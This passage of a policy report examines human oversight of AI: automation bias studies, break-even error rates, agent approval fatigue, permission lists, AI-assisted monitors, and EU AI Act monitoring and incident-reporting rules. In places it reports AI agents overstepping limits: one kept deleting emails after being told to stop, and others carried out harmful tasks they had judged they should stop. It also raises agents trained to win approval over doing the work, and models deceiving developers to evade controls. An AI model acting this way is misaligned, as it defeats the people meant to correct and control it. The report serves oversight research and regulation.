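If all errors are equally bad, the best criterion depends on the ratio of right to wrong decisions, and the officer should override only when the evidence in the file is at least 49 times as likely to appear with a wrong decision as with a right one. An officer with a sensitivity of 1.5 who followed that rule would correct about eight wrong decisions a year and overturn about five right ones. This caution prevents the harm but leaves almost no benefit. To do much good, the officer has to become better at telling good decisions from bad ones, for example by looking at payslips that the software misread. Gaube and colleagues make the same point about the conditions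 of the job, saying that the clues have to be accessible and visible and arrive in time.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) mainly warns that a single accuracy figure can also hide large differences between overseers. One officer might miss 80 of the bank's 200 errors and create 98 new ones, while another misses 160 and creates 18. Both finish with 178 errors, but the first officer changes far more of the software's decisions, and the errors harm different customers.

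Tests with planted mistakes can overstate the benefit of human oversight if they contain a higher share of errors than real work does. Suppose an officer reviews 400 test files, 40 of which contain planted mistakes. The officer catches 28 of the mistakes and wrongly overrides 18 of the 360 correct decisions, so errors fall from 40 to 30. If only 2% of 10,000 real decisions were wrong, an officer who performed at the same rates would raise the number of errors from 200 to 550. An inspector should therefore recalculate the test result using the system's real error rate.

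In the knee-scan study, clinicians appear to have corrected more errors than they introduced. The study's table of outcomes implies that the AI was wrong in about 9% of readings. The clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 67% of those cases, and went wrong in only 0.7% of the cases where the AI was right. That is well below the break-even limit of 6.7%, at which they would have introduced as many errors as they corrected.

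### Checking answers outside one's expertise

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people who knew little about the subject, unlike the clinicians, who knew about knees. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, in this case that the AI was probably right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot answered three of each person's four correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the chatbot.

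The second study gave overseers much better conditions. Its 106 freelancers each earned at least $840 for working through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They knew the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". For half of them, the AI also wrote a list of things to look up to help them check its answer. The group with the list averaged 73%, the group without it 74%, and the AI 75%.

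After checking online, participants often became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one of the AI's claims may have made people trust its conclusion. A wrong answer about a contract can contain several true statements about contract law, and a reader who confirms those may never find the mistake.

A separate group of ten people did the research without any AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored lower than almost everyone. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result gives some reason to doubt that showing overseers the AI's answer always helps.

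The first study's figures also make it possible to estimate hit and false-alarm rates, and to compare them with the other cases:

| | AI wrong | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Break-even limit | Errors with overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bank | 2% | 60% | 10% | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| Knee scans | 9% | 67% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot answers | 25% | 38% | 18% | 12.5% | 29% |

The third row overstates how well the participants caught errors, because in 20 of their 72 hits the chatbot had switched to the right answer and argued for it during the conversation. Both studies used OpenAI models from 2023. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so overseers have fewer errors to find and the acceptable rate of false alarms is lower.

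### Discriminatory advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice from an AI system. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train two kinds of AI model to predict who would perform well. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" kind did not.

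Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some worked alone, some had the fair AI's advice and some had the generic AI's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Working alone, they had tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women.

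Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. Their results show that both concerns can be present at once. The professionals ignored much of the advice, but its small effect on each choice still changed which group did better overall.

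The payment scheme may have contributed. Participants earned more if the person they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either AI than they did by using their own judgment, so anyone who rejected the generic AI's advice out of fairness risked losing money. Real lenders and recruiters may face the same conflict. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

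The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy-design team, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This gives drafters a strong reason to require testing the software for discrimination across groups before anyone relies on a loan officer to notice it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to try to make overseers think for themselves is to have them record a preliminary decision before they see the AI's recommendation. Green, though generally pessimistic, cites experiments in which this improved the final decisions. For example, a loan officer who has already concluded from the file that an applicant can repay has a reason to check again if the AI recommends refusing the loan.

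But Recchia and colleagues also had participants answer before seeing the AI's answer, and this did not protect them from its mistakes. The participants' first answers were close to guesses, so they had little reason to defend them. Answering first probably suits a radiologist better than someone checking work in an unfamiliar subject. It also takes time. In the knee-scan study, the AI saved almost five seconds a scan, and clinicians would lose most of that if they had to reach their own diagnosis first.

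Another approach is to show overseers the case for both answers. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half of the participants read an argument for each answer before they questioned the chatbot. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did clearly better than the others on questions the chatbot got wrong. This result is promising but needs replication, because the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

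### Training, warnings and explanations

According to Sterz and colleagues, training overseers and showing them the AI's confidence have inconsistent benefits. The knee-scan study included both. Beforehand, the clinicians saw examples of the AI's mistakes and were told not to rely on it completely. During the study, a coloured bar on the screen marked uncertain diagnoses. The clinicians were still misled most often when the AI's confidence was low.

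Longer courses may not solve this either. AI-Rx, a health-care newsletter, describes a trial in which 44 physicians took 20 hours of AI training and then diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's help. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the cases. The newsletter concludes that training does not prevent automation bias. But every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

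Warnings about a specific case look more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases alongside ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case that showed how three other AI models rated the recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, AI models can make the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer might make the physician trust it more.

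Lawmakers often require explanations in the hope that overseers will spot faulty reasoning. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found that deliberately biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. With explanations added, accuracy still fell by about nine points.

Lumbroso reviews experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether or not it was right. People were better able to tell good advice from bad when they could check something, such as a source, or notice an inconsistency. These findings support rules like Colorado's, which require reviewers to consider primary evidence.

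Practice may not be enough to teach overseers when to ignore an algorithm's advice. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article says that oversight sometimes works, for example when drivers take over from self-driving cars, and argues that the law should require tests to find out when it does.

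### Better interfaces

Most experiments last an hour or two, while real overseers do the job for months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved.

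The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. In the ninth week the researchers gave them a new interface that let them filter conversations, share interesting ones with colleagues, save some for later, receive feedback and message students. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions.

The tutors liked choosing which conversations to read, and the sharing feature gave them a sense of community. Seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery. But they still doubted that their reviews mattered, and they had some reason to, because the course had used their comments to change the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that the organisation has to act on what overseers report and tell them that it has done so, because a better interface cannot resolve their doubts.

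The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. With only eight tutors on one course, it cannot establish that people miss more errors when they are bored and see no effect from their work, although that is plausible.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

The break-even formula suggests a different remedy, which is to give overseers a set of decisions with a higher share of errors. Suppose the bank can identify 1,000 doubtful decisions out of its 10,000, and these include 150 of the 200 errors. If overseers review only the doubtful decisions, 15% of what they review is wrong, and the limit on false alarms rises from 1.2% to 10.6%.

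The loan officer who overrides 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones would correct 90 errors and create 85. That is only a slight gain, but reviewing all 10,000 decisions at the same rates would create far more errors than it corrected. The officer also has ten times as long for each file. If the extra time meant overriding 70% of wrong decisions and only 5% of right ones, the total number of errors would fall from 200 to about 138. Nobody would look for the 50 errors in the other 9,000 decisions, so those applicants would still need a way to appeal.

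A related approach withholds the AI's advice when it is likely to mislead. In the knee-scan study, the researchers found that the AI did more harm than good when its output fell in a middle range, which covered 16 of the 200 scans. They estimated that hiding the diagnosis for those 16 would have cut cases of automation bias by 41.7% and total mistakes by 8.6%, while losing 3.2% of the AI's helpful corrections. They calculated these figures from existing readings and did not test the approach with clinicians.

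Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied a similar method in which a second model selects predictions to hide from clinicians. They focused especially on patient groups for whom predictions are less accurate, and found that suppression can improve the joint performance of clinicians and AI. A hospital using this method would have to check that no group of patients lost the benefit of the AI altogether.

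### When people and AI do better together

In the knee-scan study, the clinicians and the AI could correct each other's mistakes, and they did better together than either did alone. The clinicians scored 87.2% alone, the AI's diagnoses were right about 91% of the time, and together they reached 96.4%.

Recchia and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy in making decisions but improve results in creating content. Adding the AI usually helped when the people were better at the task, but when the AI was better, adding people usually made the result worse than the AI's alone.

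These averages do not show that a bank should remove its loan officers, because an officer may have information the software lacks, such as the reason for a drop in income, and most experiments give people and software the same information. In an earlier study by Bowman and others, people with a chatbot beat both unaided people and the chatbot alone, possibly because they had knowledge it lacked. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs that participants answered the factual questions they knew and left the rest to the chatbot. That advantage shrinks as models learn more facts, but a model does not automatically learn what happened to a particular applicant last year.

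### Who takes the blame

Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a wrong facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. Green points out that the chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

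The investigators were partly to blame, since the match was clearly wrong and they could have checked it. But the chief and the companies had put an unreliable system into use, and it was the lower-ranking people who were punished. Green sees the same convenient shift of responsibility in Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

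Even a careful overseer will miss errors. The hypothetical loan officer who catches 60% of mistakes still misses 80 a year, all in files with the officer's name on them. Any one of these may look like negligence to someone who already knows the right answer. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses signal detection theory to work out that a sensible person should demand less evidence of a problem when the system raises an alarm and more when it doesn't. Leaning towards a good system's advice is therefore reasonable, even though it sometimes leads to a mistake.

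*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same theory to calculate a person's share of responsibility from how well the person and the system can each detect the signal. This calculation could help an employer tell whether an officer was careless or faced a task where mistakes were likely even with care, but only if someone had measured the officer's hit and false-alarm rates beforehand. Proof is difficult without such records. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision, partly because people may disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been.

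Blame also changes how overseers behave. If a bank disciplines officers for the errors they miss but ignores the correct decisions they overturn, they will override more often, and false alarms caused most of the damage in the loan example. The judges who detained defendants against an algorithm's advice may have had a similar motive, since the public notices when a released defendant commits a crime but rarely hears about someone who stayed in jail needlessly. A law could reduce this pressure by making the deployer responsible for the combined error rate of the software and its overseers, and by protecting officers who checked the evidence and recorded an honest reason.

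## Overseeing fast and autonomous systems

In most of those experiments, overseers judged one recommendation at a time, and nothing happened until they decided. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to produce a single result, and its overseer has far more to check and much less time. Some of the actions are irreversible, and the overseer may know less than the agent about parts of the work.

A company might use an agent to run its back office, where it reads email, updates records, orders stock and pays suppliers, taking 2,000 actions an hour. If a person needed 15 seconds to review each action, one hour of the agent's work would take eight hours and 20 minutes to review. To keep up, the company would need more than eight people reviewing without a break.

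The agent acts every 1.8 seconds, so it takes eight more actions while a reviewer checks one payment. The company could make the agent wait for approval, but with one reviewer, an hour of the agent's work would take a full working day. If the agent doesn't wait, the reviewer is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop" and can only correct actions after they happen. That is enough if the agent files an invoice in the wrong folder, but not if it sends a confidential email to the wrong customer.

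A single reviewer could check a sample of 240 actions an hour, or 12% of the total. If the reviewer notices 60% of the mistakes in the sample and can still correct 90% of those, the company corrects about 6.5% of all mistakes.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each action is right 99.5% of the time and mistakes are independent, a task of 100 actions has a 61% chance of being completed without one. The research institute Data & Society (2026) treats failure as an ordinary part of how agents work, because an agent can misread the goal, plan badly, or carry out a good plan badly.

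Many companies let their agents take only a few steps without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A ten-step limit would interrupt the back-office agent every 18 seconds.

### What people approve

People who have to approve one action after another tend to stop paying attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on earlier research, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss this "approval fatigue" and argue that current agents weaken the abilities their overseers need. Other studies from 2026 measured what overseers let through.

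In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, and seven of them, such as reading private financial data, went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. A model reviewed the actions for another group. The rest set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

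Standing rules gave the weakest protection, blocking only about 40% of overreaching actions (148 of about 245 went ahead). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of those 148 actions when the agent asked. Automated review blocked 14.5 percentage points more than standing rules. Requiring approval of every action blocked 20 points more than standing rules, but participants still let through about 40% of the overreach. They might have been more careful with their own money and email.

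Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied agents that operate websites as a person would. Their 48 participants used four strategies, which differed in how users delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies based on a plan, but those strategies did not make users correspondingly better at stopping those that occurred. A law that requires only a stop button relies on users to stop problematic actions, but planning helped more with preventing them.

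Supervising an agent can also narrow what a person notices. Northeastern University's *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online* describes a study of manipulative web design, such as pages that steer shoppers towards a choice they didn't intend. People fell for these tricks more often when supervising an agent, because they concentrated on the path it had chosen.

### Developers and coding agents

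In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers, a group with more experience of supervising agents than almost anyone else. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An action such as running a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code carefully would not reveal the harm.

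In a survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve actions more freely. The survey can't show whether this explains the difference, but it gives little reason to expect that telling overseers about past incidents will make them more careful.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 programmers complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

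The time participants spent on a task was a better guide to whether they fixed the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that difference is the time it takes to make the fix, so a minimum review time might not help as much as the difference suggests.

Experienced users may be changing how they supervise agents rather than abandoning supervision. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users more often switched on automatic approval but also more often interrupted the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems in which agents performed better with a person's help than alone. Human help can therefore improve an agent's performance, but a record of 2,000 approvals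 is poor evidence that it did.

### Losing the skill to step in

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasion when they have to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues think the same thing is happening with AI agents. They cite research that links long use of AI to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

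Brain connectivity is an indirect measure, and people's own reports may be wrong in either direction. In *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents listed gradually losing their understanding of their own code as a leading concern. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". Testing the same people without AI, before and after months of using it, would provide stronger evidence.

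There is better evidence that overseers need the skill. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The percentages are rough because the experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that practice at supervising agents does not replace knowledge of the work.

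Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs. They also suggest planting known errors and arranging a break or retraining for anyone who misses them. Planted errors might also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect.

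Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while its plan is already under way. This is their reply to the common objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat a tired user's approvals as signs of success and train on them, future agents may become better at winning approval than at doing the work. This is a hypothesis, but developers can reduce the risk by independently checking a sample of approvals before training on them.

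### Contract penalties as proof of oversight

A client or regulator can seldom see whether a company's overseers could still step in. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer models a contract that might prove it. The provider promises to pay a large sum if its work fails. A provider with capable overseers rarely has to pay, so it can afford a promise that would ruin one without them. The model concerns penalties that the parties agree between themselves, not fines under the AI Act. It has four main variables:

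- *v* is the client's loss if the work fails.
- *θ* is the chance that the client can prove a failure. It is lower when the reviewer uses the same underlying AI model as the system under review, because the two then share mistakes.
- *ℓ* is the most the provider could actually pay, as a multiple of *v*.
- *m* is the multiple of *v* that people expect a court to enforce.

Because the client cannot prove every failure, the promise must be at least *v* / *θ* to compensate the client on average. If the loss is €100,000 and the client can prove 51% of failures, the provider must promise about €196,000. The promise works only if *ℓ* and *m* are both at least 1 / *θ*, which is 1.96 here. If courts enforce nothing beyond the actual loss, *m* is 1, which is too low for the promise to work.

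English courts refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer supposes that a court might accept the upkeep of human oversight as such an interest, but only where promises of this kind can really prove that the oversight exists. Whether they can depends on *m*, so the ceiling depends on itself:

next *m* = 1 + *λ* × *F*(*m*)

*F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a multiple of *m* is enough, and *λ* is the extra multiple a court allows once it recognises the interest. Bauer sets *λ* at 3 for England because a court there upheld a default interest rate four times the standard rate.

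If people expect courts to enforce 1.5 times the loss, promises work in only about 1% of cases, so the next *m* is 1.03 and the ceiling falls to the loss itself. If they expect 2.5 times, promises work in about 77% of cases, so the next *m* is 3.3 and the ceiling rises to four times the loss. The dividing line is 1.77. A long enough gap in insurance cover could push *ℓ* below that line and lower the ceiling to the loss itself, where it would probably stay even after insurers restored cover.

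The result assumes that a court recognises the interest only if such promises would work at the multiple the market expects. A judge might instead look only at the contract in dispute and see that the client chose the provider for its staff. In that case, *m* would no longer depend on itself and the trap would disappear. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this interest. The model's figures come from legal sources and an earlier paper, not from estimates based on market data. The parties may also be able to avoid the problem by making the payment part of the main bargain, for example as a fee due only if the work succeeds. A legislature could remove much of the doubt by stating that competent oversight is a legitimate interest.

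### Approving only the important steps

The most obvious way to save reviewers' time is to ask them only about actions that matter. If the back-office agent needs approval for 1% of its actions, one person can review the 20 requests an hour in 40 minutes, at two minutes each. If the company raises the share to 5%, the same person has 36 seconds for each request. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and concludes that sending them too many actions can make a system less safe.

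Developers seem to want something similar. In *Hedwig*, 11 of the 21 users preferred to check in at important milestones. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing the plan, then asking for confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. A preview lets the overseer remove a bad step before the agent takes it. The agent may still not follow the plan, although Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers often assume it will.

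Yan found that standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people still approved most of the overreach. Fewer requests help only if reviewers use the time they save to look at evidence. For a payment to a new account, the request could show the supplier's old and new details side by side.

Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A drafter could require providers to state the share of work that needs review, so that deployers know how many reviewers to hire.

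### AI-assisted review

Another model can review 2,000 actions an hour without fatigue. In Yan's experiment, automated review blocked almost as much overreach as requiring human approval for every action. Automated review alone would not satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight by natural persons, but it could select which actions those people see.

A separate check can help even if it uses the same model as the agent. In *SEAM* (2026), researchers showed models what an agent would see during a harmful task and asked whether to stop or proceed. One model, without extended reasoning, answered "stop" on 277 of 450 harmful tasks. As an agent, it carried out 354 of the 450, including 189 where it had answered "stop". If the separate answer had been binding, the number of harmful tasks carried out would have fallen to 165. For another model, with extended reasoning, it would have fallen from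 78 to 9 out of 445. These counts cover only harmful tasks, so a regulator would also need to know how many harmless ones the check would block.

In the 165 remaining failures, the agent and the check made the same mistake. Using a different model for the check should help, but perhaps less than expected. Bauer cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, on one task, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A deployer therefore has to test the agent and its reviewer together, and repeat the test when either changes.

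### Limits on permissions

A company can also withhold the means to do harm. If the back-office agent can prepare payments but not send them, it can't empty the account even if its overseer is inattentive. The limit has to be in the software that handles the payment, because an agent may not follow instructions. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

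Developers also want limits of this kind. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the responses developers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A company can easily make many actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing email for ten minutes or keeping deleted files for 30 days. Even a late review then has some value, because the company may still be able to undo the action.

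*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) finds 12 kinds of failure in 695 incidents, all of which occurred at both levels of autonomy it compared. What users could see, stop and undo depended on how a company had set up the agent as well as on the model. The same agent may therefore be fairly safe in one office and dangerous in another, which is a reason to place duties on the deployer as well as the provider.

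### Lists of forbidden actions

A list of forbidden actions is in many ways the agent's equivalent of an output restriction, because both settle the question in advance. The list can even be easier to enforce, because a payment program can compare an amount with a limit more reliably than a filter can judge a picture. For the back-office agent, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
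| Change its own permissions or switch off the log | Forbidden |
| Pay a new account, or any sum over €5,000 | A person confirms |
| Email someone outside the company for the first time | A person confirms |
| Delete a record | Allowed, but recoverable for 30 days |
| Pay a known supplier | Allowed, up to a daily total |
| Read invoices and draft replies | Allowed and logged |

Only one row is an outright ban, because few actions are wrong in every context. Deleting old customer files is routine, but it may be destruction of evidence if the company is being sued. Emailing a spreadsheet to the accountant is harmless unless a second sheet contains the staff's medical records. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* describes tests in which the user's instruction was innocent and the harm came from the circumstances or the result. The failure rate exceeded 90% even for models with safety training.

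Software may also put an action in the wrong category. Yan built a classifier that reads the description of each tool an agent can use and labels what the tool does, such as spending or deleting. Its labels exactly matched human reviewers' labels for 69 of 100 new tools, which were chosen partly because they were difficult, and agreed on the main action for 90. The classifier labelled each tool rather than each use, so using a tool to delete a draft would get the same label as using it to delete the accounts.

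A list also needs a rule for whatever it leaves out. In Yan's experiment, five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and went ahead automatically. Manheim and Homewood observe that something like a fuel-injection pump is too fast for human supervision, but that fixed limits work for it because engineers can define every relevant situation in advance. Nobody can define every situation for an agent with free use of a company's computers. A drafter can narrow the problem by listing the actions the agent may take without asking and requiring it to ask about anything else. The agent will then stop more often, particularly in its first weeks, and each stop uses some of the reviewer's limited time.

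## Monitoring systems after release

Tests before release cover only the situations their designers thought of, so someone has to monitor what the system does once people use it. To enforce an output restriction, an authority has to learn that a forbidden picture exists and which product made it. Enforcing an oversight duty requires finding out whether overseers catch errors, which leaves much less evidence.

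If a bank's officers overrode 6% of the software's refusals last year but only 1% this year, the software may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reading the files. To find out, the bank could take 500 refusals that officers accepted and have colleagues review the files without knowing what the software recommended. If the colleagues would have approved 50 of them, the officers are probably missing many mistaken refusals.

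Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) use the diesel emissions scandal to show how badly a fixed test can fail. For more than ten years, carmakers sold millions of diesel cars with illegal software. Regulators relied on one precisely defined laboratory test, so it was easy to write software that recognised the test and turned off the emission cleaning at other times. An AI provider can make a test fail in a similar way without cheating, by improving its system mainly on the questions it expects a tester to ask.

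### The monitoring plan

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means systematically collecting and reviewing data on how a system behaves after release. Providers must follow a written plan, monitor the system throughout its life, and use the data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

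The provider must monitor the system after release, but deployers hold most of the evidence. A credit-scoring vendor may see the scores, while the bank knows which borrowers defaulted, which refusals its officers reversed and who complained. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, but it doesn't list what to send. The vendor's contract should therefore specify a regular report, perhaps with monthly totals of refusals, overrides and successful complaints for each version of the software. Police forces need not hand over sensitive operational data.

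The Commission had to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026, but the Digital Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template. The European Parliament and Council explain that this lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. This helps small vendors but makes monitoring results harder to compare. If one vendor counts every changed decision as an override and another counts only reversed refusals, an authority can't tell whose customers supervise the software better. A short compulsory list of figures would have solved this and still left the rest of the plan flexible.

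### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
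- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. There are also outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
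| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

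The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning and accountability as aims of these reports. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance, but the Commission published the draft on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined.

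In credit scoring, one mistaken refusal is probably not a serious incident, but software that marks people down because of their ethnicity probably does cause one, because it breaches equality law. The 15-day reporting period starts only when somebody becomes aware of the breach, and a provider that never compares results across groups may never become aware. Article 73 therefore depends on the data that Article 72 makes the provider collect. A drafter could fix this by starting the period when the provider knew or should have known of the breach.

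The Omnibus changed who receives some reports. When the AI Office supervises a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the provider reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. National financial supervisors generally remain responsible for credit scoring by banks.

The Omnibus postponed the main duties in Chapter III of the Act but not Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73, so both articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026. They probably have little effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, and the grace period protects products already on the market.

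Most image generators are not high-risk, so Article 73 does not require their providers to report breaches of the new output bans. Providers must correct misuse that they observe or hear about, but authorities will depend largely on complaints, whistleblowers and their own searches. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, including a person shown in an image, but that person may not know which product generated it. It could therefore be useful for a law on forbidden images to require providers to report how many they found and how those images got past the safeguards.

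### General-purpose models and frontier developers

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights. The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company not to report.

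*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only the EU and China had compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California followed with SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of incident:

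- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

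New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, covers a similar group of developers and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has happened.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | National authority or AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
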